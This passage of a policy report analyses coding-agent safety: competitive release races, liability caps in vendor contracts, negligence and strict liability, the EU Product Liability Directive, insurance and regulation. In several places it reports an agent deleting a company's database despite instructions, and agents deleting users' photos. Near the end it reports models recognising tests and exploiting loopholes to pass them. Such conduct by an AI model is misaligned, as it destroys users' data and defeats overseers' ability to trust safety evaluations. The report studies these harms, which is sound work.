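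The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if the other follows later. Possible reasons include switching costs and data from early users, which helps improve the product. A better AI model can also help its developer program the next one faster.

Suppose a product earns $100 million per period if it is safe and has the whole market. It has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case releasing it costs the company $1 billion. Testing would certainly reveal the danger. A company that releases alone without testing can expect to lose $10 million in the first period, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. The companies would do best together if they waited.

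The temptation to release early comes from the later market share. Suppose the chance that both products are safe is 85.5%, which reflects a moderate correlation between their risks. If the first company keeps 70% of the market instead of half, its lead is worth 0.2 × 0.855 × $100 million, or $17.1 million. That exceeds the expected loss, so both companies release untested products. Smaller advantages lead to other outcomes:

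| Share kept by the first company | Value of not being second | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $17.1 million | Both release early |
| 60% | $8.6 million | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | $4.3 million | Both wait |

In the middle case, neither company wants to release early on its own, because its expected loss of $10 million would exceed its gain of $8.6 million. But if it expects its rival to release early, it wants to do the same, because they would share the market and the expected loss would fall to $5 million each. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", in which each company releases because it expects the other to, even though both would be better off waiting.

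When tests are perfect, similar products make an early race more likely. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies are more likely to end up competing and an early lead becomes more valuable. Coding tools that rent the same AI models are similar in this way.

Competition can also make companies release products too slowly. If tests are poor and the products share risks, each company may wait for the other to release first and reveal the danger. For instance, a coding-agent vendor could let a rival remove permission prompts first and then watch for accidents. If both wait, they might hold back a useful product longer than is best for them jointly.

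The size of the first-mover advantage is therefore crucial, and in coding tools it looks fairly small. GitHub Copilot was one of the earliest AI coding assistants, but Claude Code overtook it during 2026. Askell and colleagues also note research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers. But a vendor that overestimates the benefit of being first may still rush.

### Where the models disagree

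Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that danger grows with the number of competitors. Choi and colleagues keep the number at two and find that the danger comes from rewards for being first and from the competitors having similar technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see advantages in consolidation, while Choi and colleagues favor support for open-weight models, which could bring in more competitors.

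Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a company can learn from its mistakes. In the Toulouse model by Choi and colleagues, a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so an early release has some value as an experiment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind a disaster that would leave nobody able to learn from it. Most coding-agent accidents are closer to the Toulouse case, because the vendor can repair its product after an agent deletes a customer's data, even if the customer never recovers it. If criminals stole a highly capable model, or the model escaped its developer's control, the accident would be closer to the disaster case.

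Neither model closely resembles a market in which buyers compare safety before choosing. In Choi and colleagues' model, a safe company does benefit if its rival's product fails, because it then has the market to itself. But the only precaution a company can take is to delay, and Choi and colleagues leave spending on safety for future research.

### Can a careful leader pull its rivals up?

Anthropic has argued that competition can instead raise safety standards, which it calls a "race to the top". If a leading company adopts a safeguard and still succeeds, customers, employees and lawmakers may start to expect the same of its rivals. Anthropic's published comparison of auto mode with Codex is one attempt to make safety a selling point. This approach could work for accidents that harm customers, but for harm to the public, the argument depends more on employees, lawmakers and the companies'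 own sense of responsibility.

Safety policies are some of the best evidence for the idea. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, though most measures to manage AI risks remained voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason other companies wrote policies, because governments were also pressing them to do so.

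OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators may be another example, since it announced them a month after Anthropic announced its own. But agreements with four organizations probably took longer than a month to negotiate, so OpenAI may have been planning them before Anthropic's announcement.

The strongest evidence against a race to the top concerns the most expensive promise. GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause (Anthropic, 2026).

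Anthropic gave competition as a central reason for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

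The new version is only partly a retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These could help outsiders see what the company is doing. But they cost much less than stopping work on a new model, so they are weaker evidence of how much business the company would give up for safety.

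Anthropic expected its rivals to carry on even if it slowed down, which conflicts with one result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, because they can keep up at a slower pace. That result depends on rivals believing the commitment, and a company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it likes. The old pledge also applied only if Anthropic failed to build protections in time, so it gave rivals that expected Anthropic to succeed no reason to slow down.

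Askell and colleagues identified conditions under which AI companies could cooperate on safety. Companies need to trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. They must also lose little if others break the agreement, and gain little by breaking it themselves. A unilateral pause does badly on the last two conditions, because the company that stops could lose its position within months and the others could win its customers.

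Critics worry that Anthropic's decision will make other companies less willing to make commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The decision seems to be part of a wider trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies backing away from earlier promises, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments".

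In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. In his view, both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Both claims could be true, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still less careful than it would be without them.

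Developers don't seem to have punished Anthropic for dropping the pledge. The share of developers using Claude Code more than doubled between January and the middle of the year. Most of them may never have heard of the pledge, and those who had may have seen no connection to the tool they used for work. This is roughly what one would expect when a company drops a pledge that mainly protected the public. Over the same period, Anthropic kept improving auto mode, which protects paying customers and saves them time.

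Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that it could hold back a product without a formal promise. Customer demand alone can't easily explain that decision. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and holding back one product is a weaker assurance than a commitment the company can't easily withdraw.

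## Who pays for the damage now, and would stricter liability help?

A vendor can lose money after an accident because customers leave or because the victim demands compensation. But under the main vendors' standard contracts, a customer whose data an agent destroys can usually recover no more than a year's fees, and often nothing. Stricter liability would give vendors more reason to prevent such losses, but a badly designed rule could make customers less careful.

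### What the contracts promise

Most vendors have separate terms for businesses and individuals. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has a *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and *Terms of Service* for individuals. Anthropic has *Commercial Terms of Service* for businesses and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for individuals. Anthropic says the consumer terms apply to developers who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan.

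Nearly all of these contracts contain a liability cap, a term that limits what a seller must pay for damage its product causes. Many also rule out payment for certain kinds of loss, whatever the amount:

| Vendor and customer | Most the vendor will pay | Compensation for lost data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses | Past 12 months' fees | None for indirect losses, which include lost data |
| Anthropic, individuals | Past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
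| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 version) | Past 12 months' fees | None for indirect losses |
| Cursor, businesses | Past 12 months' fees | None |
| Cursor, individuals | Past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None for indirect losses |
| GitHub, individuals | No figure given | None |
| Replit | Nothing | None |

The entry for Replit comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Online services normally refuse to pay for indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* reports that 292 of the 352 platforms the service follows do so.

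Vendors promise little about how well their agents will work. Anthropic provides its service "as is". OpenAI and Cursor go slightly further, promising businesses that the product will broadly match its documentation. That promise could help a customer if a documented safeguard didn't work, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave live data alone.

The contracts also give customers most of the responsibility for preventing accidents. Anyone who turns on automatic code execution in Cursor accepts all the risks, including data loss, and business customers must keep their own backups. GitHub requires individuals to review, test and validate whatever its AI produces. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* disclaims liability for the consequences if a customer accepts Devin's output or fails to review it. Anthropic tells individuals not to rely on an agent's actions without independently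 checking them, but checking does little to help if the agent has already deleted something.

Replit divides the work more evenly. It backs up the databases it manages, while customers must approve sensitive actions and treat each approval as "a real review, not a click-through". Replit's contract therefore relies on a level of care that few people take. Claude Code users, for example, approve nearly all permission prompts.

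Other terms make it harder to bring a claim or to learn about a product's risks:

- Cursor's business customers must bring federal claims within one year of the event and state claims within two. If an agent wrote a security hole that criminals exploited three years later, the customer would be too late.
- Replit added compulsory individual arbitration and a ban on class actions in August 2026, with 30 days to opt out, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Anthropic's business terms also require arbitration. Private hearings reveal less to other buyers than a public trial would.
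- Cursor's customers may not probe the service for weaknesses. They may share test results only if they include everything others need to repeat the tests, which a company that tests an agent on confidential code may be unable to do.
- Anthropic's individual users must cover its losses if someone else sues it over what their agent did.

OpenAI and Cursor lift their liability caps for gross negligence, which means falling far short of ordinary care. Anthropic's business terms contain no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law allows, and California's highest court held in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for intentional harm. Large customers can also negotiate better terms.

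### What a cap does

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a customer a $100,000 loss. The expected damage is $100 a year. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $500, the vendor expects to pay $0.50, and the customer bears the other $99.50.

Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $10 per customer. It would prevent $50 of expected damage but save the vendor only $0.25 in compensation. The vendor would pay for it only if it also protected the vendor's reputation or attracted buyers.

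The earlier inequality, in which care pays when *d* × *R* + *G* > *C*, left out legal damages. If *P* is what the vendor must pay victims after an incident, the condition becomes

*d* × (*R* + *P*) + *G* > *C*.

In the example given with the inequality, a $1 million safeguard was worth buying only if an incident would cost the vendor about $16.7 million. If an incident destroyed $100,000 of data for each of 100 customers and the vendor had to pay for all of it, *P* would be $10 million, and a reputational penalty of $6.7 million would be enough. With a cap of $500 per customer, *P* is only $50,000, so the reputational penalty would have to be nearly $16.7 million.

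A liability cap also discourages lawsuits. Someone who pays $20 a month for Cursor could recover at most $120 under its individual terms, which wouldn't pay for an hour of most lawyers' time. A class action could combine thousands of small claims, but many of these contracts forbid class actions.

Caps aren't necessarily bad for customers. A vendor can't tell whether a $20 subscriber will use the agent on a hobby project or on a company's only customer database, so unlimited liability would force it to charge everyone for the most expensive accidents. The customer knows what its data is worth and can often protect it more cheaply. If buyers also knew how risky each agent was, they would pay up to $50 more for the safer product in the example, and the vendor would buy the safeguard despite the cap. The cap does the most harm when buyers can't tell which product is safer, which is often the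 case with coding agents.

### Why copyright is different

Vendors do accept a large legal risk for their customers on copyright. A coding agent might reproduce someone else's code, and the owner might sue the customer who used it. Several vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all exempt this promise from the caps on their liability to business customers.

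Vendors introduced these guarantees partly because some customers feared copyright claims over AI output, as Smith and Nowbar explained in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* (2023). Microsoft had already defended customers against patent claims for about two decades, so it was extending an existing practice. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic all offered some protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended this protection to unfinished products and removed the usual cap on it, whereas OpenAI and Cursor accept no liability for their own test versions.

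No vendor in the table offers business customers a similar guarantee against data loss. There are several likely reasons:

- Buyers' lawyers asked about copyright. They read contracts before a purchase, and authors' complaints about AI were already in the news. The risk that an agent would delete a database was less familiar in 2023, when most coding assistants only suggested code.
- The vendor knows more about copyright risk. It chooses or rents the model and can filter out copied code, while the customer can't inspect the training data. With data loss, much depends on the customer's passwords and backups.
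- A copyright guarantee may be cheap. Few copyright owners sue the users of coding tools, but accidental deletions happen regularly.
- The vendor has its own reasons to fight copyright claims. If a court ruled against one customer, owners could sue many others and the vendor itself. A payment for one lost database sets no such precedent.
- A data-loss guarantee would attract the riskiest customers. Companies without backups would value it most, and it could also make others less careful about keeping them.

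Vendors attach conditions to their copyright guarantees to deal with careless customers. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filters. GitHub covers Copilot users who have turned on a filter that detects duplicated code, and Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* lists the protection as a benefit of the Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI's guarantee can lapse if the customer modifies the output or turns off safety features, according to ConductAtlas. The condition on modifying output could exclude a lot of ordinary programming, since developers often edit what an agent writes.

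A vendor could offer a limited guarantee against data loss, such as up to $10,000 for customers who keep the sandbox on and back up their data daily. If those customers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss each year, the guarantee would cost the vendor about $10 per customer annually. At a 1 in 5,000 chance, it would cost only $2. A safer vendor could therefore afford a more generous guarantee, which buyers can check more easily than an accident rate. That is why Akerlof listed guarantees among the remedies for markets in which buyers can't judge quality.

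### Negligence and strict liability

Unless a contract says otherwise, courts mostly use two rules to decide who pays for an accident. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand defined this failure in economic terms, as skipping a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

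Both the vendor and the customer can prevent losses from coding agents, and a good rule should encourage both of them to do so. Suppose an accident costs $100,000, the vendor can add a safeguard for $200 per customer each year, and the customer can keep better backups for $100. These invented figures show the total cost of each combination:

| Who takes care | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
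|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Vendor only | 0.5% | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| Customer only | 0.4% | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| Both | 0.1% | $100 | $300 | $400 |

The total cost is lowest when both the vendor and the customer take care. If the vendor never has to pay for damage, the customer keeps backups, but the vendor skips the safeguard unless its reputation is at stake. Without the safeguard, the total cost is $500. If the vendor must always pay in full, it adds the safeguard, but the customer has no reason to spend $100 on backups. The total then rises to $700, so this simple form of strict liability is worse than no liability.

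A negligence rule avoids the problem. A vendor would expect to pay a careful customer $400 in damages if it skipped a $200 safeguard, so it adds the safeguard. The customer then bears any remaining losses, so it keeps backups. Strict liability works equally well if customers who fail to keep backups can't collect compensation. Many courts instead reduce compensation by the customer's share of the fault, which weakens the incentives but can still keep both sides careful.

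In a negligence case, the court has to decide whether the vendor should have trained its AI model differently or added another check, which few judges can assess. The court might also overlook a precaution that nobody outside the company knows about. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge this. The vendor pays for accidents even if it took reasonable care, so it has a reason to look for precautions that outsiders would miss. Its price will also reflect the damage, which discourages people from using agents for jobs where the risk exceeds the benefit.

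Strict product liability is less strict than it sounds, because the victim must still show that the product was defective. When the victim claims that the design was defective, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to Hand's test.

### Who would have to pay PocketOS?

The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it can be for a victim to recover its losses. A contract claim against Cursor would probably fail under terms like its current ones, because they exclude liability for lost data. Under such terms, PocketOS would also have accepted the risk if it had turned on automatic execution.

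A negligence claim would require a court to examine all four parties:

- Railway is the easiest target for Hand's test. It already delayed deletions in its web dashboard, so extending the delay was presumably cheap, and another customer's earlier loss had given it some warning.
- Cursor's harness let the agent send a destructive command that nobody had requested. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that the agent had instructions not to run such commands unless explicitly asked. A check that blocked them would have cost something in convenience, because developers sometimes do want to delete things.
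- Anthropic trained the model, which admitted afterward that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. A court would have to decide whether better training was feasible and whether Anthropic could rely on Cursor to add protections.
- PocketOS had left a powerful access token where the agent could find it, and its own fallback backup was three months old. In its defense, Futurism quotes founder Jer Crane's statement that the company was running "the best model the industry sells" with explicit safety rules.

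A court might well have divided the fault among them. But PocketOS would first have had to overcome the economic loss rule, which often bars lawsuits over carelessness or defective products when the only loss is money. The rule usually doesn't apply when someone is injured or when the product damages other property. Courts adopted it partly because companies can agree in their contracts on who bears financial risks, and partly because one mistake can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people.

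It isn't clear whether a database counts as property for this purpose. In insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona treated lost programming as physical damage in 2000, but an appeals court held in 2003 that data and software weren't tangible property. Because Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, most of the remaining harm was an outage, lost bookings and extra work, which look like purely financial losses.

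The car-rental companies that depended on PocketOS would have an even weaker case against Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. The rental companies had no contract with any of the three over the agent, and they lost reservations rather than property. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1927, when a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller and the company renting the ship sued for the time it couldn't use it. The rental companies could seek compensation from PocketOS, but PocketOS's own contracts may limit what it owes them.

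Strict liability wouldn't remove these obstacles by itself, because the economic loss rule generally applies to it too. To change who pays in a case like this, lawmakers would have to allow claims for lost business data and stop vendors from excluding them by contract.

### What the courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the vendor of a coding agent must pay for data its agent destroyed. Even so, Replit promised Lemkin a refund, and other vendors may settle complaints privately.

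Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is the closest existing case. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, although CrowdStrike argued that the economic loss rule barred such claims. The ruling let the case continue without deciding who was right. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted damages in the single-digit millions at most, less than 2% of the roughly $500 million Delta says it lost.

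Delta's argument depends on CrowdStrike having released its update to every computer at once. A coding-agent customer could make a similar argument if a vendor had shipped an untested change to millions of users. Gross negligence would be harder to prove when one agent makes an unusual mistake on one computer, especially if the vendor had tested the agent and the customer had turned off its protections.

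### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage but needn't show that the maker was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume a defect. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

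Several parts of the directive address problems that weaken reputation as an incentive. A vendor can't use a contract to exclude or cap this liability, so a $100 cap wouldn't limit a valid claim. If a tool vendor and a model provider are both responsible for the same damage, the victim can demand the full amount from either. If a software update under a company's control causes a defect after the sale, the company can't use the timing as a defense.

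Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there will have to rely on older laws until it acts, because private parties generally can't use an EU directive directly against each other. Those older laws often leave it unclear whether software is a product.

For coding agents, the main limitation is who can claim and for what. Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can receive compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not data that the victim uses for professional purposes, even if the victim also uses it privately. Lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Some examples show how narrow the result is:

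| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist's agent deletes the only copies of family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| The same photos, but with a free and complete backup | Probably not, because there is no material loss |
| A freelancer loses files used for both paid work and private projects | No |
| A company like PocketOS loses its customer database | No |
| Customers of that company lose bookings | No |
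| Strangers' personal details leak from an application an agent built | No, though privacy law may help them |

The first case is realistic, since both Codex and Claude Code deleted original photos in Wang and colleagues' tests. But coding agents are mainly tools for work, so the directive will not cover most of the damage they do.

The directive could still make agents safer for businesses, because a vendor that adds a recovery folder to protect hobbyists will probably give it to everyone. This would work best for safeguards in the agent itself and would do less to protect large companies' live databases, because few private individuals have them.

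A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to make progress. Businesses harmed in Europe therefore still depend on their contracts and each country's ordinary law.

### The case against stricter liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability adds little for widely sold products whose makers already face pressure from customers and regulators. They looked at small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found little evidence that lawsuits had made them safer. They also estimate that each dollar of compensation costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

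Those expenses can cancel out the benefit of greater safety. In the example with the $200 safeguard, strict liability with a duty to keep backups lowered the total cost from $500 to $400. Vendors still pay $100 per customer each year in compensation for the remaining accidents. If legal fees add another $100, the total returns to $500. A negligence rule would do better here because careful vendors would owe nothing, although disputes about whether they had been careful would also cost money.

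Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had too little evidence to dismiss a whole field of law. Market pressure depends on buyers learning which products are dangerous, and lawsuits can help them learn because courts can force companies to reveal internal documents. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker when buyers can't judge a product's safety and few regulations apply. Coding agents fit that description fairly well, although independent tests such as Gray Swan's could help buyers judge their safety.

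Critics also worry about small vendors. A startup with $2 million can't pay for a $20 million accident, so the last $18 million of damage gives it no extra reason to be careful. A large company would take the whole $20 million into account. Strict liability could therefore burden established vendors more than their financially weakest rivals, and could make it harder for small companies to find insurers and investors. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would give small companies more reason to be careful, but would make it even harder for them to find coverage and funding.

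Open-source tools are free, so their developers can't raise prices to cover claims. If volunteers who work on an agent like OpenCode risked paying for strangers' lost databases, many would stop. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable, which puts the cost on a business that earns money from the tool.

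Stricter liability could also be unfair to careful customers. Suppose half of a vendor's customers keep good backups and expect to lose $10 a year, while the other half don't and expect to lose $190. If the vendor had to compensate everyone, it would need to charge each customer about $100 more a year, and the careful half would subsidize the careless half. Denying compensation to customers without good backups would reduce this problem but lead to more disputes over whose backups were good enough.

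Liability could also encourage the wrong safeguards. If a court treats a user's approval as proof that the user accepted the risk, vendors will want to show more permission prompts, whether or not anyone reads them. Courts could discourage this by asking whether a prompt gave the user a realistic chance of noticing the danger. A vague prompt asking to run a setup script would then give the vendor little protection from liability.

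These objections are weaker against a narrow rule than against full strict liability. For example, the law could stop vendors from excluding liability for data lost while a customer was using the default protections and keeping backups. Customers would still have a reason to be careful, and vendors would have a reason to make the defaults work.

### What insurers do

Insurance premiums could help buyers compare the risks of AI coding agents. If covering one agent cost $100 a year and covering another cost $50, a buyer could tell which one the insurer considered riskier without studying accident reports. This would work only if insurers offered such cover and knew which agents were safer.

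Many insurers have instead tried to avoid AI risks they can't estimate. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in several types of professional and management liability policy. These exclusions may change little for destroyed databases, because standard general liability policies already didn't count electronic data as tangible property.

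Cyber insurance is a better fit, since it often pays to restore data and can cover income lost during an outage. But some policies pay only after a security failure, such as a break-in. If an agent uses a valid password to delete a database, the loss may not be covered, so a customer would need a policy that also covers accidents caused by its own staff and systems.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular audits. Car insurers similarly fund crash tests, partly because safer cars lead to fewer claims.

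No insurer appears to publish prices that differ by coding agent, so there is little evidence yet that premiums reward the safer ones. Claims are too rare for insurers to compare agents quickly. An insurer would need a year of records on roughly 47,000 customers of each agent to distinguish one with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a claim from one with half that risk. The most popular agents have that many users, but a new vendor doesn't, and each major model release could make the old records less useful.

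Insurers may therefore start by rewarding precautions they can check, such as separate backups and access tokens that can't delete live data. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the situation mattered much more than the choice of model. These rewards would give customers a reason to set up their systems safely but would do little for a vendor whose agent was safer than its rivals'.

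## When is regulation needed, and which kind?

Liability makes a vendor pay after an accident, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. The case for regulation is fairly weak when an agent deletes a customer's database, because better liability rules could address most of the problem. It is stronger when an agent writes insecure software that harms strangers, and strongest for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Existing laws cover each of these cases to some extent, but so far they mostly require plans and reports.

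### Liability afterwards or rules in advance?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four questions that help decide between the two:

- Who knows more about the risk? Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, so it works well when companies know more than the regulator.
- Could the company pay for the harm? If not, liability gives it no reason to prevent the part of the damage that it can't pay for.
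- Would the victims sue? A company that expects to escape lawsuits has less reason to be careful.
- Which system costs less to run? Lawsuits happen only after accidents, while a regulator has to check careful companies too.

The answers differ for the three kinds of harm:

| | Deleted customer database | Insecure software that harms strangers | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Vendor and customer | Vendor, though regulators know the common security mistakes | Developer knows its model, governments know some of the threats |
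| Could the company pay? | Large vendors could | Large vendors could, but many small application owners couldn't | No |
| Would victims sue? | They know what happened, but contracts block most claims | Often not, because the harm is hard to trace or too small for each victim | Possibly, but they couldn't recover most of their losses |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability | Rules against common mistakes | Rules, because few companies build the most capable models |

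When an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the main obstacle to holding the vendor liable is the vendor's contract. Lawmakers could limit those contract terms without telling anyone how to build an agent. A regulator would find it hard to write a rule that anticipated every accident, because the causes vary. PocketOS lost its database because an agent used an access token it had found, and the Claude Code user lost files because an agent followed folder pointers.

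Strangers harmed by insecure software have a harder time suing, since they may not know that an agent wrote it. But some mistakes are familiar and easy to check for, such as leaving a database open for anyone on the internet to read. A rule against these mistakes could prevent harm that would never lead to a lawsuit.

Catastrophes fail two of the tests for relying on liability, badly enough that rules set in advance look necessary. A serious problem remains, because a government that doesn't understand a model may require the wrong precautions.

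### Using both together

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows why the best policy often combines the two. A company that spends *x* on care has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. If it has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, it chooses *x* to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Society would be better off if the company minimized *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is what it spends on care plus the expected harm. The company's own expected costs equal this total only if victims always sue and the company can always pay. A regulator avoids this problem by requiring a certain level of care, but it can't see how much harm each company might do, so it has to set the same standard for all of them.

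Suppose *p*(*x*) is 0.1/*x*, with *x* in millions of dollars, so spending $1 million leaves a 10% chance of an accident and spending $2 million leaves 5%. Half of the companies could do $10 million of harm and the other half $90 million, and all of them could pay. These invented figures give the following average cost per company, counting both care and accidents:

| Policy | Victims sue 25% of the time | Victims sue 64% of the time |
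|---|---|---|
| Ideal care by every company | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Liability alone | $5.00 million | $4.10 million |
| Best uniform standard alone | $4.47 million | $4.47 million |
| Liability plus the best standard | $4.47 million | $4.08 million |

When victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to what a regulatory standard achieves on its own. When they sue more often, the best policy is a low standard backed by liability. The regulator can then lower the spending on care it requires from about $2.2 million to $1 million, because the more dangerous companies will spend $2.4 million anyway to avoid lawsuits.

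Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to invest in safety, much as victims' failure to sue does. In this example, a company whose assets would cover only 1% of the damage from a catastrophe would spend a tenth of the ideal amount on preventing it, even if victims were certain to sue.

Companies may also underestimate a danger that the regulator understands better, and Shavell shows that a standard can correct for this. An agency that received accident reports from every vendor might notice a pattern that no single vendor could see.

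### Can a safety standard make agents less safe?

A regulator of coding tools would have to decide whether to set standards for the model provider, the tool vendor or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that the wrong choice could reduce safety. In the paper's model, a provider first invests in an AI model's performance and safety, a second company improves both for its own market, and the two share the revenue.

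In one of their examples, each unit of safety earns 1 in revenue, which the provider and the tool vendor split equally, and a company that raises safety by *b* pays *b*². Without regulation, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the vendor adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose the law requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. Even though the product already meets this standard, the law can make it less safe, because the provider can now stop investing in safety and leave the vendor to reach 0.4 alone. The provider's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the provider saves its investment of about 0.06, so its profit rises slightly. The vendor's profit from safety falls from about 0.19 to 0.04.

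Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this type, some weak standard will backfire this way in a wide range of cases, as long as the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. The problem doesn't occur if the standard applies only to the provider. Well-chosen standards for both companies can make both better off. If the law requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit from it rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would have invested more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law gives it that assurance.

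Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In the model of one provider and several competing firms, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. In the earlier example with five firms, each chose about 38 units of safety training, so a requirement of 30 would change nothing. A requirement of 50 would cut accidents per sale by about 24% and raise each firm's combined cost of training and accidents by only about 4%. But a requirement of 200 would nearly triple that cost, and firms might stop using the AI model. Strict standards for the provider could similarly drive it out of the market.

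The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how companies respond to each other:

- In Laufer and colleagues' example, the tool vendor normally adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider does. If the provider does less, the product becomes less safe and earns less. A standard forces the vendor to make up the difference, so the provider can cut its spending without losing as much revenue.
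- In Tsoy's model, firms would make up the difference even without a standard, because accidents cost them money. A weak standard therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.
- Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing in safety. If it leaves more work to the firms, they will pay less for access. In the other model, the provider receives a fixed share of revenue and doesn't have to compensate the vendor for its extra costs.

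Coding tools have features of both models. A provider that charges every tool vendor the same usage price doesn't have to lower it when one vendor spends more on safety, which makes it more plausible that regulation will backfire. But Cursor and GitHub Copilot can switch to another provider's AI, and the main versions of both models leave out competition between providers. Given this uncertainty, a weak standard that applies only to tool vendors looks like the riskiest choice.

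Both models also assume that a regulator can tell whether a product meets the standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is getting harder, because AI models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A vendor could then pass an official safety test with an agent that behaves worse in ordinary use.

### Does disclosure make companies more careful?

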